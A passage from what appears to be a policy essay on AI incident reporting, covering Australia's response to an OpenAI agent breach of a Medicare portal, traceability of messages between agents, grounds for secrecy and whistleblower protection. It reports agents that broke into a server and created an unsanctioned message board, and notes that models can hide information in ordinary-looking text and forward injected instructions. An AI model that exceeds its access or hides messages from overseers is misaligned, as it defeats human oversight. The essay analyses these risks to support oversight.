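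The Australian government was slow too. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for AI safety. A reporting law should therefore name a recipient who is on duty at all hours. The minister's early briefing also resembled OpenAI's own description of what its agent hadn't touched, while the agency's staff were still checking their logs to see whether that description was complete. They were right to check, because OpenAI had the most to lose from its own report.

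A parliamentary committee on AI was already at work when the breach became public. In October it advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report makes 46 recommendations. The law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), lists among them clear deadlines for reporting incidents, independent evaluation and auditing, and access for evaluators similar to an employee's. Laboratories such as OpenAI that train models outside Australia might meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes.

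An evaluator with that access could have told Australia in August, without waiting for OpenAI to finish its analysis. But the evaluator would have needed the right to contact a foreign government directly, and OpenAI might have objected that the same records contained other countries' secrets.

None of this is law yet. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review by officials. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty. Albanese went further, promising mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, with a bill due in 2027.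 His government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders can't check whether the remedies fit what went wrong.

### Messages between agents

Suppose the housing office replaces its agent with two, from different suppliers. An intake agent reads the payslips and sends a decision agent the message "Case 4312, income 2,123". The decision agent compares 2,123 with the limit of 2,100 and cancels the subsidy. It reports its reason accurately and its arithmetic is correct, but the decision is still unlawful. The intake agent arguably made no error either, since it was instructed to report the household's income and giving an average is one way to do that. Pustozerova and colleagues describe this kind of incident, in which every component works as expected and the fault lies in how they interact.

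To find the fault, an investigator would have to read the message and learn which agent sent it, and may be unable to do either. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two programs to negotiate with each other and found that their messages drifted from normal English when both kept learning. The researchers prevented this by keeping one program's language fixed. More recently, researchers have built language models that pass each other internal numbers instead of text. This can be faster, but a tribunal would have no text to read.

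The simplest remedy is to require agents to communicate in ordinary language whenever the result could affect somebody's rights, and to have the channel, rather than the agents, keep a copy. Pustozerova and colleagues would also record which communication protocol and version the agents used, and suggest that a component might have to meet requirements for tamper-resistant reporting before joining a system.

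Each agent can have its own identity and sign its messages with a digital key, so that every message can be traced to its sender. The record should also include the chain of delegation. For the intake agent, this would run from the housing office, through the decision agent that requested the income, to the intake agent itself. If the office's staff had used a shared password for both agents, the log would show only that "the housing system" had sent a message to itself, and the two suppliers could keep blaming each other.

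A signature proves which key produced it, but not that the agent was following its instructions or that the key hadn't been stolen. An agent can also faithfully forward a malicious instruction it picked up from a document, so investigators have to trace the content back beyond the agent that signed it.

Readable messages can also mislead. "Income 2,123" is clear English, but it leaves out the one fact that mattered. The office could fix that by requiring the intake agent to send all three monthly figures. Hidden information is harder to deal with, because language models can conceal it in text that looks ordinary. Having another model paraphrase each message before delivery may destroy the hidden part, but it might also drop a figure or a condition. The system would then need to keep both versions, and the original signature would cover only the original message.

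Agents may also find channels that nobody meant them to have, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up their message board. A rule about official channels doesn't cover these, so operators also have to monitor shared storage and network traffic.

### Reasons for withholding information

Most grounds for secrecy justify withholding something only from certain people, and often only for a time. For example, personal data is a strong reason not to publish the housing agent's log, but a poor reason to withhold the log from the tribunal and no reason to withhold the tenant's own file from her.

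Publishing a security flaw in a portal before anybody has fixed it invites others to exploit it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is even roughly right, a company should tell the owner of a vulnerable system at once and the public only after the repair. The Medicare portal went offline on 15 September. Three days later, an official at the agency was still planning to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Similar flaws may have existed elsewhere in the service, but by then the government also had its own reasons to want control of the announcement.

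Trade secrecy can justify withholding a model's weights or training methods, but a company will rarely need to hide what its system is for or that the system broke into someone's server. The difficult cases involve evidence that is commercially valuable but also needed to judge a safety claim, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's report.

Companies also worry about incriminating themselves. In the United States and Australia, individuals can often refuse to give answers that would incriminate them, but companies have no such privilege. The EU's courts let the Commission demand documents and facts from a company in competition cases, but not an admission that it broke the law. A developer's lawyers may still advise the company to write down as little as possible, and an engineer who made a mistake may have a legal right to stay silent.

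The Australian committee would address this with limited-use protection. If a company had to give certain authorities information about possible unauthorised activity, a regulator couldn't use that information to penalise the company, but could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on what it found. This seems a reasonable way to get early reports, provided the protection doesn't cover false or incomplete ones. Under such a rule, Cruise would have had good reason to mention the dragging on the first day, and would still have faced prosecution for omitting it.

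European aviation shows that reporting can be compulsory while the people who report are protected. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU regulation that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", under which people who report honest mistakes aren't normally punished for them. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting.

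### Between publishing everything and nothing

California keeps incident reports out of its public-records system and requires its emergency-services office to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Confidential filing gets the authority the facts quickly, but the public has to trust the authority to read and act on them. It may not do so, as New York City's weak enforcement of its law on hiring software suggests.

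Summaries can also reveal individual reports. Suppose an authority publishes a category of incident only if it contains at least five reports, so that nobody can pick out a single company. A company that suspects a rival has had an unusual incident could file four invented reports in the same category. Once the authority published all five together, the company could subtract its own four to isolate the rival's. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of attacks like this on aggregated data. Broader categories make the attack harder, but they also hide rare incidents, which may be the ones other developers most need to know about.

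A marked redaction lets readers see that something is missing. Under SB 53, a large developer that removes material from the safety documents it must publish has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years. An authority that doubts the stated reason can then ask for the original. If Cruise had stated in its report that it was withholding details of the car's movement after the impact, NHTSA would have known to ask for them.

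All of these arrangements depend on the company admitting that an incident happened. When it doesn't, an employee may be the only other source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the gravest risks when they report those risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The UK has no equivalent law for AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the gaps in British rules.

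The two gaps are connected. Whistleblowing laws usually protect people who report a violation or a serious danger. An OpenAI employee who had written to the Australian government in August would have been revealing a minor breach that the company did not have to disclose, and might have had no protection. If companies were required to report such incidents, a company's silence would itself be a violation that the employee could report.
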